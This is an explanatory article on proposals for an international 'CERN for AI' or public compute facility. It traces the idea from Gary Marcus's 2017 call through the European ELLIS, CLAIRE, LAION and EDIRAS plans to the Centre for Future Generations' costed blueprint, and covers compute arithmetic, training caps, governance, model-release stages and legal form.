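# Proposals for a CERN for AI or an international public compute facility

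## What a "CERN for AI" can mean

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international institution through which countries would pool money, researchers or computing power for artificial intelligence. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland. Since 2017 scientists, think tanks, the European Commission and a United Nations advisory body have put forward such plans, not all of them under that name. The plans have little in common beyond pooling resources. Some would create a laboratory with its own staff, others would give computing time to researchers who lack it, and a few would give one international project the sole right to build the most powerful AI systems.

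### CERN and the borrowing of its name

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954. According to CERN's brochure, they hoped to restore European science after the war, stem the loss of researchers to other countries and foster peaceful collaboration. The member states pay for accelerators too large for any one university, and most of the scientists who use them have jobs elsewhere. CERN had 2,633 staff and 12,236 users at the end of 2017, and a budget of about 1.15 billion Swiss francs (Stix, 2021). CERN (2025) counted 12,406 users at the end of 2024, of whom 38 per cent worked at institutes outside the 25 member states. The United States, which has only observer status, accounted for 2,101 users, more than any member state.

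The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed CERN as a model for AI at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 7 June 2017. He was then a professor at New York University and had recently sold an AI start-up to Uber. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, organised the summit and published rough live captions, in which Marcus points "down the street" to CERN and suggests something like it for global AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) treats this as the first time the idea was raised in public.

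Marcus had three reasons. First, intelligence has many components, so psychologists, neural network researchers and program verification specialists would have to work together. Second, AI ought to be a public good but was on course to belong to a handful of companies. Third, no existing kind of laboratory seemed likely to produce the next advance, because companies were commercialising the latest techniques while academics worked in small, separate groups. Two days later, Marcus used the phrase itself, according to the captions of ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit, Plenary 10* (2017): "I propose to have Cern for AI".

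A longer version appeared that July as an opinion article in The New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward* (2017). In the text reprinted by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Marcus envies physicists for having thousands of colleagues and billions of dollars, and for sharing their results with the world. The article proposes an international mission to teach machines to read. Marcus wanted to pool people and results, and the article does not mention chips or data centres.

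Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the comparison for that reason. In ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit, Plenary 12* (2017), he said that physicists had set up CERN because they needed a "$65 billion piece of equipment", and that AI researchers needed no such thing. CERN's machines cannot have cost that much, since the figure exceeds fifty years of the budget that Stix reports, and CERN's founders had wider aims than buying equipment. Still, *Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reports that Marcus agreed with Russell that a CERN for AI would not need immense spending on equipment.

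Marcus spoke of a global collaboration, but Stix lists his idea among proposals for pan-European laboratories funded by most EU member states. A larger change is the emphasis on equipment. Stix notes that European scientists who issued their own calls in 2018 soon asked for shared computing "at Google scale". The need for expensive machines, which Russell thought AI could do without, has become the usual argument for comparing such projects to CERN.

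### Compute, and why countries want to pool it

*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it. An *AI chip*, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor that performs a great many simple multiplications and additions at once. Engineers first designed GPUs (graphics processing units) to draw images. Researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and the networks could then grow much larger. Training means passing data through a network repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time. It uses more compute than any other part of building a model, and a large run often needs thousands of chips linked into one system, called a *cluster*.

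The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations. One operation is one *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, and the total follows from four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A thousand chips could reach the same total, but they would need almost two and a half years. A bigger cluster mainly saves time, and because the field changes month by month, a result that arrives two years late may be of little use.

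At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 AI chips cost $300 million and 100,000 cost $3 billion, excluding networking, buildings and electricity. The larger sum is more than twice CERN's annual budget, as Stix gives it. States that want to stay near the front also have to keep buying new chips, because an AI cluster falls behind within a few years as faster processors come out, whereas physicists can use a collider for decades.

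Clusters contain chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of a cluster's computing power. The *H100-equivalent* converts them to one unit, the performance of a single H100. If a newer chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, 40,000 of them equal 100,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because the ratio between two chips depends on the number format used. It also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter in a large training run.

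Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, but the pooling proposals focus on compute because it behaves like ordinary property. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and that one person's use of them does not prevent others from using them. A chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others and an inspector can count. A country without chips therefore cannot get them by copying, but one that pays for a tenth of a cluster can contract for a tenth of its hours. Sastry and colleagues also stress that a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. This suggests another motive for pooling, since small buyers may get better terms as a group than alone.

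The same paper lists a joint AI "megaproject" and the redistribution of compute between countries among possible policies, though its authors disagree about which of the listed policies are desirable. They also say that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do. Compute is the part of the problem that Marcus left out, but a well-equipped facility would also need to attract good researchers.

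### Four things that proposals pool

Suppose that twenty governments raise $3 billion between them, enough for the 100,000 chips above. They could do quite different things with it.

A "CERN for AI" can mean a *shared laboratory* that several states would fund and that would employ researchers and run its own compute. Its director and governing council would choose the research. A member state would get a vote on the council, posts for its scientists and a claim on the results.

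Or they might buy the same chips, hire only the engineers needed to run them, and give out *access time*, the right to use a stated share of a facility's compute for a stated period. A university group with 2 per cent of the machine for three months would have 2,000 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation would provide about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The group, not the facility, would decide what to train.

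A *capacity fund or network* pays for or brokers compute, data and skills training for countries that lack them. It need not own any chips. It could fund rented cloud computing, scholarships and datasets in neglected languages. The governments that contribute most would expect little or no computing time for their own laboratories.

The *sole developer* is a joint international project that alone may carry out AI training above an agreed limit. Funding of $3 billion would not be enough to create one, because every company and government outside the project would also have to stay within the limit, and someone would have to check that they did. The few proposals for a sole developer come from authors who think unrestricted competition at the frontier is too dangerous to continue.

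A shared laboratory and a scheme for access time may have the same buildings and chips, but they differ in who chooses the research. A capacity fund differs from both because the countries that contribute to it are largely not the ones that use it. Only the sole developer model stops outsiders from doing something they were free to do before.

CERN itself is hard to classify. It is a shared laboratory in that it employs staff and runs its own machines, but its users outnumber its staff by more than four to one, and for visiting physicists it is largely a place that provides access to a collider. A proposal to copy CERN may therefore mean either a laboratory or a facility that mainly provides access. The best place to check is the budget, where a large payroll for scientists suggests a laboratory and a small one suggests an access facility. Some uses of the label are broader still. GCSP names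 two projects that have relied on the analogy: InvestAI, an EU public investment programme, and the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched.

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop a "Large Physics Model", a project that fits none of the headings in this section. The partners plan to train the model on billions of simulated proton collisions from CERN's biggest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. At present a chain of specialised programs turns detector signals into particles that physicists can analyse, and a single model might learn the whole chain. CERN says it wants to share the resulting capabilities with the physics community and that other sciences might benefit later. According to *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026),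 the partners disclosed neither a budget nor a timeline. The planned model is a tool for particle physics, and the announcement does not commit any government to pooling money for AI or offer outside researchers a share of a computing cluster.

### Limits on training

Some proposals, especially those for a sole developer, make sense only alongside a *training cap*, which is an agreed limit on the compute that a single training run may use or that one party may hold. Limiting training runs and limiting holdings have different effects. In both examples below, the chips run at 40 per cent utilisation.

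A limit per run caps the number of FLOP used in a single training run. If states set it at 10²⁵, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a permitted run every three days, with no limit on how many models it trained. Enforcement is difficult because an inspector who counts the chips in a data center still does not know whether they were used that month for one large run or thirty small ones.

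A limit on holdings caps the number of chips a party may have, best stated in H100-equivalents. Inspectors would find this easier to check, but it limits how fast a party can compute, not how much it can compute in total. A party with 1,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days if it kept them all on one job, and several parties under the limit might combine their chips unless the rules forbade it. Sastry and colleagues describe a related measure, physically restricting the networking between chips, which would make it hard to join them into a large cluster.

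Either rule would weaken over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Sastry and colleagues count this among the main problems for any hardware-based control. A cap that holds back the most capable systems this year might not do so in three years unless its administrators keep lowering it.

A proposal for a shared facility that doesn't mention caps may be workable under a limit per run but impossible under a limit per holder. A public cluster of 100,000 chips could operate much as planned under a limit per run, because it would serve many users with modest jobs. Under a limit of 1,000 chips per holder, the same cluster would be illegal unless the treaty exempted it or treated each user as the holder of a separate share.

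Four questions, then, can be put to every proposal:

1. What does the money buy?
2. Who pays?
3. Who may use it?
4. What does the proposal assume about limits on frontier training, meaning training runs at or near the largest scale reached so far?

In 2017, Marcus called for a CERN for AI that would fund many scientists to work together and make their results open to the world. He did not specify which governments should provide the money or mention limiting anyone's training of AI models.

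## European scientists' calls for a public AI laboratory

In 2018, a year after Marcus called for a CERN for AI, two groups of European researchers published more detailed plans directed at European governments. They feared that American companies were hiring away Europe's best AI scientists, and they wanted public institutions attractive enough to keep them. Both groups asked for good computing facilities but did not specify how much compute they needed. By 2023, compute had become central to the argument.

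### The open letters of 2018

Machine learning researchers published the first letter on 24 April 2018, proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) for basic research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. ELLIS (2018) took as its model the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation with laboratories in several countries. Like EMBL, ELLIS would have several laboratories, located at the top academic sites in its partner countries. It would recruit its own scientists, some of them into permanent posts, and host part-time fellows, visitors and doctoral students. The press compared the proposal with CERN, as in The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018).

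Each laboratory would need about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years, on the scale of a major institute of Germany's Max Planck Society. The signatories did not set the number of laboratories, but ten would cost €1 billion to equip and eventually €300 million a year to run, less than a third of CERN's annual budget. Host countries would pay for the local infrastructure and running costs. The signatories' only request on compute was for "outstanding facilities and computing infrastructure". They wanted joint research with industry to be openly publishable and would let researchers found companies on their inventions, with ELLIS taking a modest share. They did not say whether outsiders could download the models.

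CLAIRE (now CAIRNE), the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, published its own letter on 18 June. Its founders thought machine learning too narrow a base. *A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, proposed covering the whole field, including automated reasoning, planning and robotics. Existing laboratories would form a network, and a new central hub would house a large computer centre, robotics laboratories and test facilities. The hub would employ programmers and technicians but no permanent researchers; scientists would come from their home institutions for limited periods, for example on sabbatical. Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, expected the hub to host up to 800 researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020).

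A hub full of visitors would resemble CERN, where most users also have jobs elsewhere. But Hoos and his co-authors wrote that AI had "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility" than physics, and they called their plan a "distributed" CERN for AI. The plan included enough computing to support research on a level with large private companies, and a shared repository of datasets for researchers across Europe. They deliberately left the financing for later. CLAIRE's *FAQ* adds that the public would own the results of publicly funded research. This is a weaker commitment than releasing models openly, because a public body can charge for a model it owns or keep it private.

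The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals. In a later position paper, ELLIS reported that it had 11 fellowship programmes, a European PhD programme and a set of research units, but the intergovernmental organisation was still only an aim. The units, mostly at existing institutions, had together committed more than €200 million of their own money. Each unit has to invest at least €1.5 million a year for five years, a twentieth of the annual budget envisaged in the letter for a full laboratory.

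Renda (2024) compared several European proposals in *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS. CLAIRE had worked with the robotics association euRobotics to expand its plan. The revised version kept the hub and network but called for €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, or €17 billion to €20 billion a year, more than fifteen times CERN's budget.

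### LAION's supercomputer for open models

CLAIRE (2023) argued in its statement on the future of AI in Europe that leadership in AI requires "massive, unified and AI-specific computational infrastructure". LAION, a German non-profit association, gave a figure for the infrastructure needed. It had compiled the dataset of images and captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, so its members knew how much a small organisation could do with public data and how a lack of chips would limit its work.

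On 29 March 2023, the association LAION launched *Securing Our Digital Future*, a petition calling on the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to fund a research facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators. Running at 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The petition contains no budget, but LAION estimated the cost at roughly $5 billion in an undated slide presentation. That is plausible, since the chips would cost about $3 billion, leaving $2 billion for networking, buildings and power.

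LAION had the clearest position on openness. The facility would train *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks, and publish them as open source. Researchers would also get access to the training data, which they cannot inspect when a company offers its model only as an online service. Small companies and public bodies could adapt the models and run them on their own machines. Most beneficiaries would not need time on the cluster because they could use the published models.

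Nobody can recall an openly released model once others have copied it, even if it proves dangerous. To address this risk, LAION proposed adding safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where recognised experts would do high-risk work under public regulation. LAION also wanted the results of that work to be available to society, but it did not explain who would decide that a model was too dangerous to publish.

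The petition collected 3,627 signatures, and openPetition, the website that hosted it, lists it as never submitted. LAION later asked again for public supercomputers, this time for the EU alone, in an open letter to the European Parliament.

### A distributed institute for science

In March 2024, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, seven scientists who advise the European Commission, published *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* at the request of two commissioners. Their main recommendation was a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS).

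EDIRAS would supply "massive" computing power, cloud services, curated datasets, access to specialists, and a unit for training and research standards. It would serve scientists in all disciplines, from physics to the humanities, at publicly funded, not-for-profit universities and institutes. The advisers expected EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing joint undertaking, to provide the computing power, but they did not specify a budget or number of chips. A separate European AI in Science Council would award research grants.

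LAION wanted to build the most capable open models. The advisers rejected a single flagship objective and put the emphasis on researchers who use AI, especially in fields where few do so yet. They found that many scholars hardly knew how to access existing tools and infrastructure, a problem that a cluster of 100,000 chips would not solve. They favoured transparent public models because scientists cannot reproduce results that depend on a secret commercial system, but they said data sharing with companies or non-EU countries should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary".

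### CAIRNE's six features

Hoos and Irgens, both board members of CAIRNE, have since set out what they think made CERN succeed. They published the list in the news service Science|Business in February 2026, chiefly to show that the Commission was using CERN's name for programmes that bear little resemblance to it. According to Hoos and Irgens, CERN has six essential features:

1. An international treaty establishes it and gives it political legitimacy.
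2. It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public money.
3. Each member country appoints a scientific delegate and a political delegate to the governing body.
4. Its funding is substantial, stable and long-term, because the treaty binds the members.
5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
6. Scientists from all over Europe work there for a time and then take what they have learned home.

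Read as a definition, the list is demanding, and none of the four calls meets it.

| Feature | CLAIRE (2018) | ELLIS (2018) | LAION (2023) | EDIRAS (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Not specified | Implied by the EMBL model | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independence, public money only | Not specified; close ties to industry | Partly; also seeks industry sponsors | Public money, oversight by elected institutions | Public money; independence not specified |
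| Scientific and political delegates | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Stable long-term funding | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Ongoing funding, no term |
| One site | Partly: a hub within a network | No | Yes | No |
| Circulation of scientists | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Partly, through doctoral schools |

ELLIS's proposal comes closest to CERN as an institution but does not match it on the site. LAION's proposal matches CERN on the site but has very little of the institution. CLAIRE's founding text also matches CERN poorly, mainly because it left so much open, but also because it called for a more distributed structure and much closer work with industry. CAIRNE is now stricter than CLAIRE was about concentration and distance from business.

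Hoos and Irgens list features that CERN has, but they do not show that it needed each of them to succeed. EMBL is an intergovernmental organisation that spreads its work over several sites, so the first four features do not depend on the fifth. The list also leaves out CERN's accelerators, which physicists go there to use because they cannot build their own at home. If AI has no equivalent, as CLAIRE's founders partly conceded in 2018, the case for one site has to rest on something else.

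### One site or a network

CAIRNE bases its case for a single site on critical mass. Hoos and Irgens argue that talent, funding and infrastructure must come together in one place before anyone can solve the hardest large-scale problems. Hoos told Times Higher Education in 2020 that at the hub "you're surrounded by the top people". There is also a political argument, that a single site makes it harder to divide the money into national shares. In an earlier article, from autumn 2023, Hoos and Irgens complained that the Commission in effect returned its AI money to the member states through many modest investments, whereas American companies had concentrated large teams, computing resources and data on clearly defined goals.

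ELLIS was unconvinced. Its scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, told the same magazine that no single organisation could meet all the needs that people now label as AI. Governments might also fear that a central hub would undercut their national programmes.

The debate resumed over EDIRAS when Hoos objected, on the day the advisers published their report, that any such effort "needs a visible focal point". Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024) replied for the advisers in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, acknowledging that scientists had reached no consensus on the point. They preferred a network because every discipline in every country needs access, and because a prestigious centre could draw the best people away from universities and companies, so that governments would need other policies to compensate. They also pointed to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national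 AI institute, where a review panel had called the centralised governance structure "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole community.

The Turing example is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the panel's complaint was about who governed the institute, and a laboratory on one site can have a representative board. CAIRNE's third feature would give every member country two seats. CLAIRE also addressed the worry that universities would lose staff by proposing that its hub offer only temporary placements, with sizeable research grants for leading scholars who agreed to spend part of their time there. But a hub of short-term visitors may not produce the critical mass that justifies having one.

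Stefaan Verhulst, who studies how societies govern data and technology, also prefers a network. His article *Toward a Polycentric or Distributed Approach to Artificial Intelligence & Science* calls the comparison with CERN flawed in some respects and praises the distributed design of EDIRAS. In a post about the article, he draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how overlapping, self-governing groups manage shared resources, and recommends several autonomous centres that cooperate. Hoos and Irgens hold that CERN's principles are as relevant as they were seventy years ago, but neither side offers a test that could settle the disagreement.

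The phrase "one site" covers both people and chips, which is part of the trouble. A large training run needs a single big cluster, and a network of small ones is a poor substitute, but researchers can use the cluster from anywhere. Europe could therefore concentrate its chips and leave its scientists where they are, which is roughly the reverse of what CLAIRE's founders emphasised in 2018.

*Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (Caron, Ipp and colleagues, 2025) sets out two options for providing AI hardware in these fields. The first option, a central GPU facility, would keep its chips busier when demand comes in rare, heavy bursts, such as the training of a foundation model. It would also make data easier to share and could afford experimental hardware. However, users would compete for time, moving huge datasets would be costly, and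 several countries would have to manage the site together. The second option, expanding existing computing centres, would reduce data transfers and leave each institution in control of its resources, but it would duplicate spending and result in incompatible systems.

Caron and colleagues also surveyed 137 researchers between July and November 2024. Most respondents' applications ran on a single GPU or on one machine with up to eight, and only about 15 per cent needed several such machines. Existing centres could serve that demand. But roughly three quarters expected AI in their field to move to large-scale use within five years, and 58 per cent supported building a language model for fundamental physics, which would need far more compute. The respondents came through mailing lists, so they probably included a higher share of AI enthusiasts than the field as a whole. Caron and colleagues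 recommended that working groups draw up detailed plans for both options, and did not choose between them.

CERN itself has backed a network rather than a single site. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), a joint response by CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL to a European Commission consultation, proposed an AI research council and a federation of a few centres of excellence. All four are intergovernmental research organisations; ESO runs astronomical observatories and ILL a neutron source. They have an interest in the outcome, because large research organisations like themselves would host some of the centres. Still, CERN's management could have used the response to ask for a second CERN on one site if it thought AI needed one.

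### Attitudes to a training cap

None of these calls includes a limit on the size of AI training runs. Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek came closest in 2018, when they urged scientists to issue an "AI manifesto" like the one Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued on nuclear weapons in 1955. This non-binding statement would set out limits of responsible use and anticipate the consequences of creating human-level AI. The EU's advisers wanted a permanent body to monitor the risks of AI in research, and tools for reporting misuse such as work on biological weapons.

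LAION opposed any slowdown in AI development because it feared that this would drive the work underground and leave public researchers less able to examine advanced systems. It launched its petition shortly after a widely publicised open letter called for a moratorium, and Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presents the petition as an alternative to that letter.

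EDIRAS could operate under a strict cap on compute per training run, because most of its users would need only a small fraction of the compute in a frontier run. But LAION wanted its facility to give the public open models of the same class as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A cap below that level would defeat the facility's purpose unless the states that agreed to the cap exempted the facility.

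## The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

The scientists' calls left open most of the questions a finance ministry would ask, such as how many chips to buy, what they would cost and who would have a vote. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, tried to answer those questions in two reports. It announced the first on 4 September 2024 in a press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). Seven weeks earlier, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. The first report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, lists nine features that a CERN for AI would need and estimates its cost. The second, *Building CERN for AI* by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), followed in late January 2025 and covers research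 structure, governance, membership and legal form.

### Mission and programmes

The institution would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can each handle many kinds of task and are, roughly, safe, robust and secure, with someone accountable when they fail. Juijn and colleagues regard building such systems as an unsolved scientific problem. They think companies are badly placed to solve it because they mostly copy one another, so all of them will fail if their shared approach cannot produce trustworthy systems.

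A public institution could instead run three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One candidate is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Another is building systems that can be mathematically proven to stay within set bounds. A third is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the patterns inside a trained network that produce its behaviour.

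Petropoulos and colleagues sort the programmes into four areas. Foundational programmes would study how AI systems work and how to make them reliable. Scaling programmes would apply promising methods to large models and assemble large datasets, such as anonymised health records. Applied programmes would turn the results into tools for cybersecurity, laboratory robotics or running a power grid on renewable energy. Hardware programmes would design chips that use less electricity, and tamper-resistant features to help verify that people use AI chips responsibly.

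Foundational research would receive at least 25 per cent of both compute and staff spending. On the 200,000-unit cluster the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has in mind, that is equivalent to 50,000 units running all the time. CFG expects that without this minimum, resources would shift towards projects with quick results. It accepts that most programmes may fail, and suggests that the whole effort should be worthwhile even if only one programme in ten reaches its goal.

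### One talent hub and up to five compute hubs

The research would follow two tracks. The distributed track copies ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives a programme director a budget, a deadline and wide freedom to pay teams elsewhere, and avoids hiring researchers full-time. A new director at CFG's institution would spend three months refining a plan with independent experts and defending it, then have five to seven years to carry it out. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the work on their own premises.

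The institution would employ its own researchers for work that needs a permanent team or tight security, such as scaling up a foundation model or studying cyber defence, where an attacker could use the same findings. Each programme would belong to one of two security tiers, which Juijn and colleagues based on a scale from RAND, an American think tank. The lower tier, for open research, would need protection against amateurs and opportunistic professional hackers. The upper tier would have to withstand criminal syndicates, insiders and most operations by leading cyber powers, and its programmes would almost always stay in-house.

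The in-house researchers would share a single talent hub, in a city with good transport links and an existing AI community. The chips would go to between one and five compute hubs, wherever there is space and a steady supply of clean power. Juijn and colleagues reject spreading the chips over every member state, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data and distance slows that exchange. They calculated that even if there were five hubs with 40,000 chips each, any one of them could train models on the scale that the leading companies were then developing.

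This arrangement is also partly political. Only one country can host the talent hub, but the distributed programmes would let many others receive part of the money.

### What €30–35 billion would buy

Juijn and colleagues wanted the institution to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. They estimated it would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. Their budget covers three years.

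| Item | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 units | 200,000 at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Links between chips | Markups of 28% within racks and 15% between racks | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
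| Maintenance, governance and other costs | Lump sum | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

The first three items total €24.5 billion, which is the "approximately €25 billion" that the 2025 report gives for data centres. The arithmetic is slightly off in two places. The stated markups add €5.6 billion to the price of the chips, not €5 billion, and the stated electricity assumptions give about €0.9 billion, not €1.5 billion. These differences cancel out, so the total is unaffected.

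The Centre for Future Generations later gave a simpler ratio in a footnote about the AI Factories, the EU's existing programme of AI supercomputers. It reckoned that €400 million could buy and connect some 5,000 GB200s, or €80,000 each. Applied to the whole data centre budget, this gives:

€25 billion ÷ €80,000 ≈ 312,500 units

That is about 310,000, roughly 50% more than the 200,000 in the first report. Most of the gap arises because the later ratio leaves out buildings, cooling and power equipment, which account for roughly €33,000 of the €122,500 in capital spending per unit in the 2024 budget. The remaining €90,000 or so is still above €80,000, so the later ratio also puts the cost of the chips or their connections a little lower. For a working data centre, 200,000 is the better figure. The institution could get closer to 310,000 if the countries hosting the compute hubs paid for the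 buildings, which CFG suggests they might. Prices have changed since then and Nvidia has released newer chips, so neither figure shows what €25 billion would buy today.

Spending would average €10.5 billion a year, roughly ten times CERN's budget. Nearly four fifths would go on data centres, but the payroll, at €1.5 billion a year, would still exceed CERN's entire budget. Judged by its payroll, the institution would be a shared laboratory as well as a provider of computing time.

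The project would also have to keep replacing its chips. CFG estimates that an AI chip lasts four years on average, and replacing the GB200s on that schedule at the original price would cost over €3 billion a year. Most of the initial money would come from the EU budget, national governments and selected companies, such as data centre operators. Later income could come from licensing models, renting out computing time and letting companies fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property.

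### Who could use it

Full members would have voting rights and access to models in the upper security tier. The founders would be the EU states and the other countries of the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues expected countries outside the EU to join later, but by 2025 CFG wanted the UK, Switzerland and Canada from the start, for their money, their AI researchers in London, Zurich and Toronto, and the precedent they would set for admitting others. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in lower-security work, such as non-sensitive foundational research and products that run in the cloud.

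A country's full membership would not automatically cover its companies, and the institution could refuse a firm that had worrying ties to an untrusted government. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. Most outside academics would take part through the distributed track, in which a programme director would provide grants and compute. Unlike users of a conventional supercomputing centre, researchers with unrelated projects would have no general right to apply for machine time.

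CFG would rent private companies any compute that the programmes did not use. Juijn and colleagues also see renting to academics and companies as a way to recover most of the investment if Europe turns out to have started too late.

Member countries would control the institution through a board with one political representative each. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighting votes partly by each country's investment, requiring a weighted supermajority for major decisions, and perhaps giving the Commission a tie-breaking seat. Companies would only advise. CAIRNE, which takes CERN as its model, wants each country to send a scientist as well as a political delegate. CFG prefers political representatives alone because it considers AI already political and thinks a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board and carry out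 audits.

Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also describes a shareholder system that would pay members dividends from commercial models.

### Three stages of model release

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. CFG borrowed from work by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to propose three stages of release:

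1. Open weights. The institution would begin by publishing its models, so that start-ups and small firms could build on them without paying for the training.
2. Licensed weights. If open release would pose too grave a risk, for example in cybersecurity or synthetic biology, only qualified firms would receive the weights. They would help to fund the programmes in return.
3. Direct service. If a model reached a capability threshold that raised extreme security concerns, the weights would stay inside the institution, and a new product team would run the model for customers.

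The triggers depend on a model's capabilities, not on how much compute went into it. CFG leaves the institution to define the thresholds. It does name the decision-makers, which LAION's petition did not. An expert panel called the Scaling and Deployment Board would make recommendations, and the members' board would approve the significant decisions.

The institution would earn licence fees from licensed models but not from open ones, and CFG thinks that direct service might earn more than the programmes cost. If the institution were under pressure to cover its costs, it would therefore have a financial reason to judge its models too dangerous to publish. The expert panel is the main safeguard against this because its members would not answer to the executive director.

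Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the institution might not need to train frontier models if private developers kept releasing open models as good as the best closed ones. It would make little sense to spend public money duplicating these models when researchers could adapt them and study their safety. If developers stopped releasing them because of dangerous capabilities, the institution would have to train its own closed models in the upper security tier.

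### A Joint Undertaking instead of a treaty

CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal forms of six existing institutions, including CERN, the European Research Council and the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC. The Good Lobby favoured the Joint Undertaking, the form EuroHPC has, which the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can take money from the EU, national governments and companies. It can also do commercial work, distribute profits, set its own pay and admit countries outside the EU.

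Speed was the other attraction of a Joint Undertaking. The Centre for Future Generations says EuroHPC was operating ten months after its formal proposal. Seifert, who defends the blueprint in a blog post, counts almost four and a half years from the first public speech about CERN to the ratification of its treaty. This comparison exaggerates the Joint Undertaking's advantage, because a formal proposal comes much later in the process than a speech. By Seifert's account, CERN's founders spent only about 16 months of that time on the convention and the financing. Still, ratification by every founding state adds a delay that EU legislation avoids.

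As a Joint Undertaking, the institution would lose some independence. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that setting up a Joint Undertaking should involve new Union legislation, so EU law would create the institution and set its rules. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members of a body whose statute they had no vote on. The arrangement would probably be temporary too. The Commission's proposal for EuroHPC, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, ends that body on 31 December 2033 and ties its calls for projects to the EU's seven-year budget. CFG says its institution needs long-term commitments like those of CERN's members, which a body with an end date does not provide.

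CFG would dispute that a Joint Undertaking lacks independence. In a later submission to the Commission, *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, it recommended the same legal form because it would keep a research body outside the Commission's structure, with freer hiring and less bureaucracy. That is a fair point against running the institution as a Commission department. But Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, ask for more than administrative freedom. CFG's version would not meet their condition of independence, because it would take corporate funding and might give the Commission a deciding vote.

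The legal form does not guarantee good administration either. CFG calls EuroHPC a cautionary tale and traces its administrative problems to unclear governance rules. It adds that EuroHPC chose to impose restrictive hiring conditions on itself, which a CERN for AI would need to avoid. EuroHPC had 36 staff at the end of 2023, while CFG's budget for a CERN for AI assumes 3,000.

### Criticisms and replies

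Two critics doubt that large general-purpose models deserve so much money, though neither was writing about CFG's design. Kemp (2025), in a foresight note for the European Parliament, writes that more data and processing power might not fix the weaknesses of current generative AI, and that less prominent approaches could give the EU a competitive advantage. Science|Business reports that Hess, who has studied the Commission's planned Gigafactories (a set of much larger AI data centres), thinks the Commission is betting too heavily on generative AI and should "start small".

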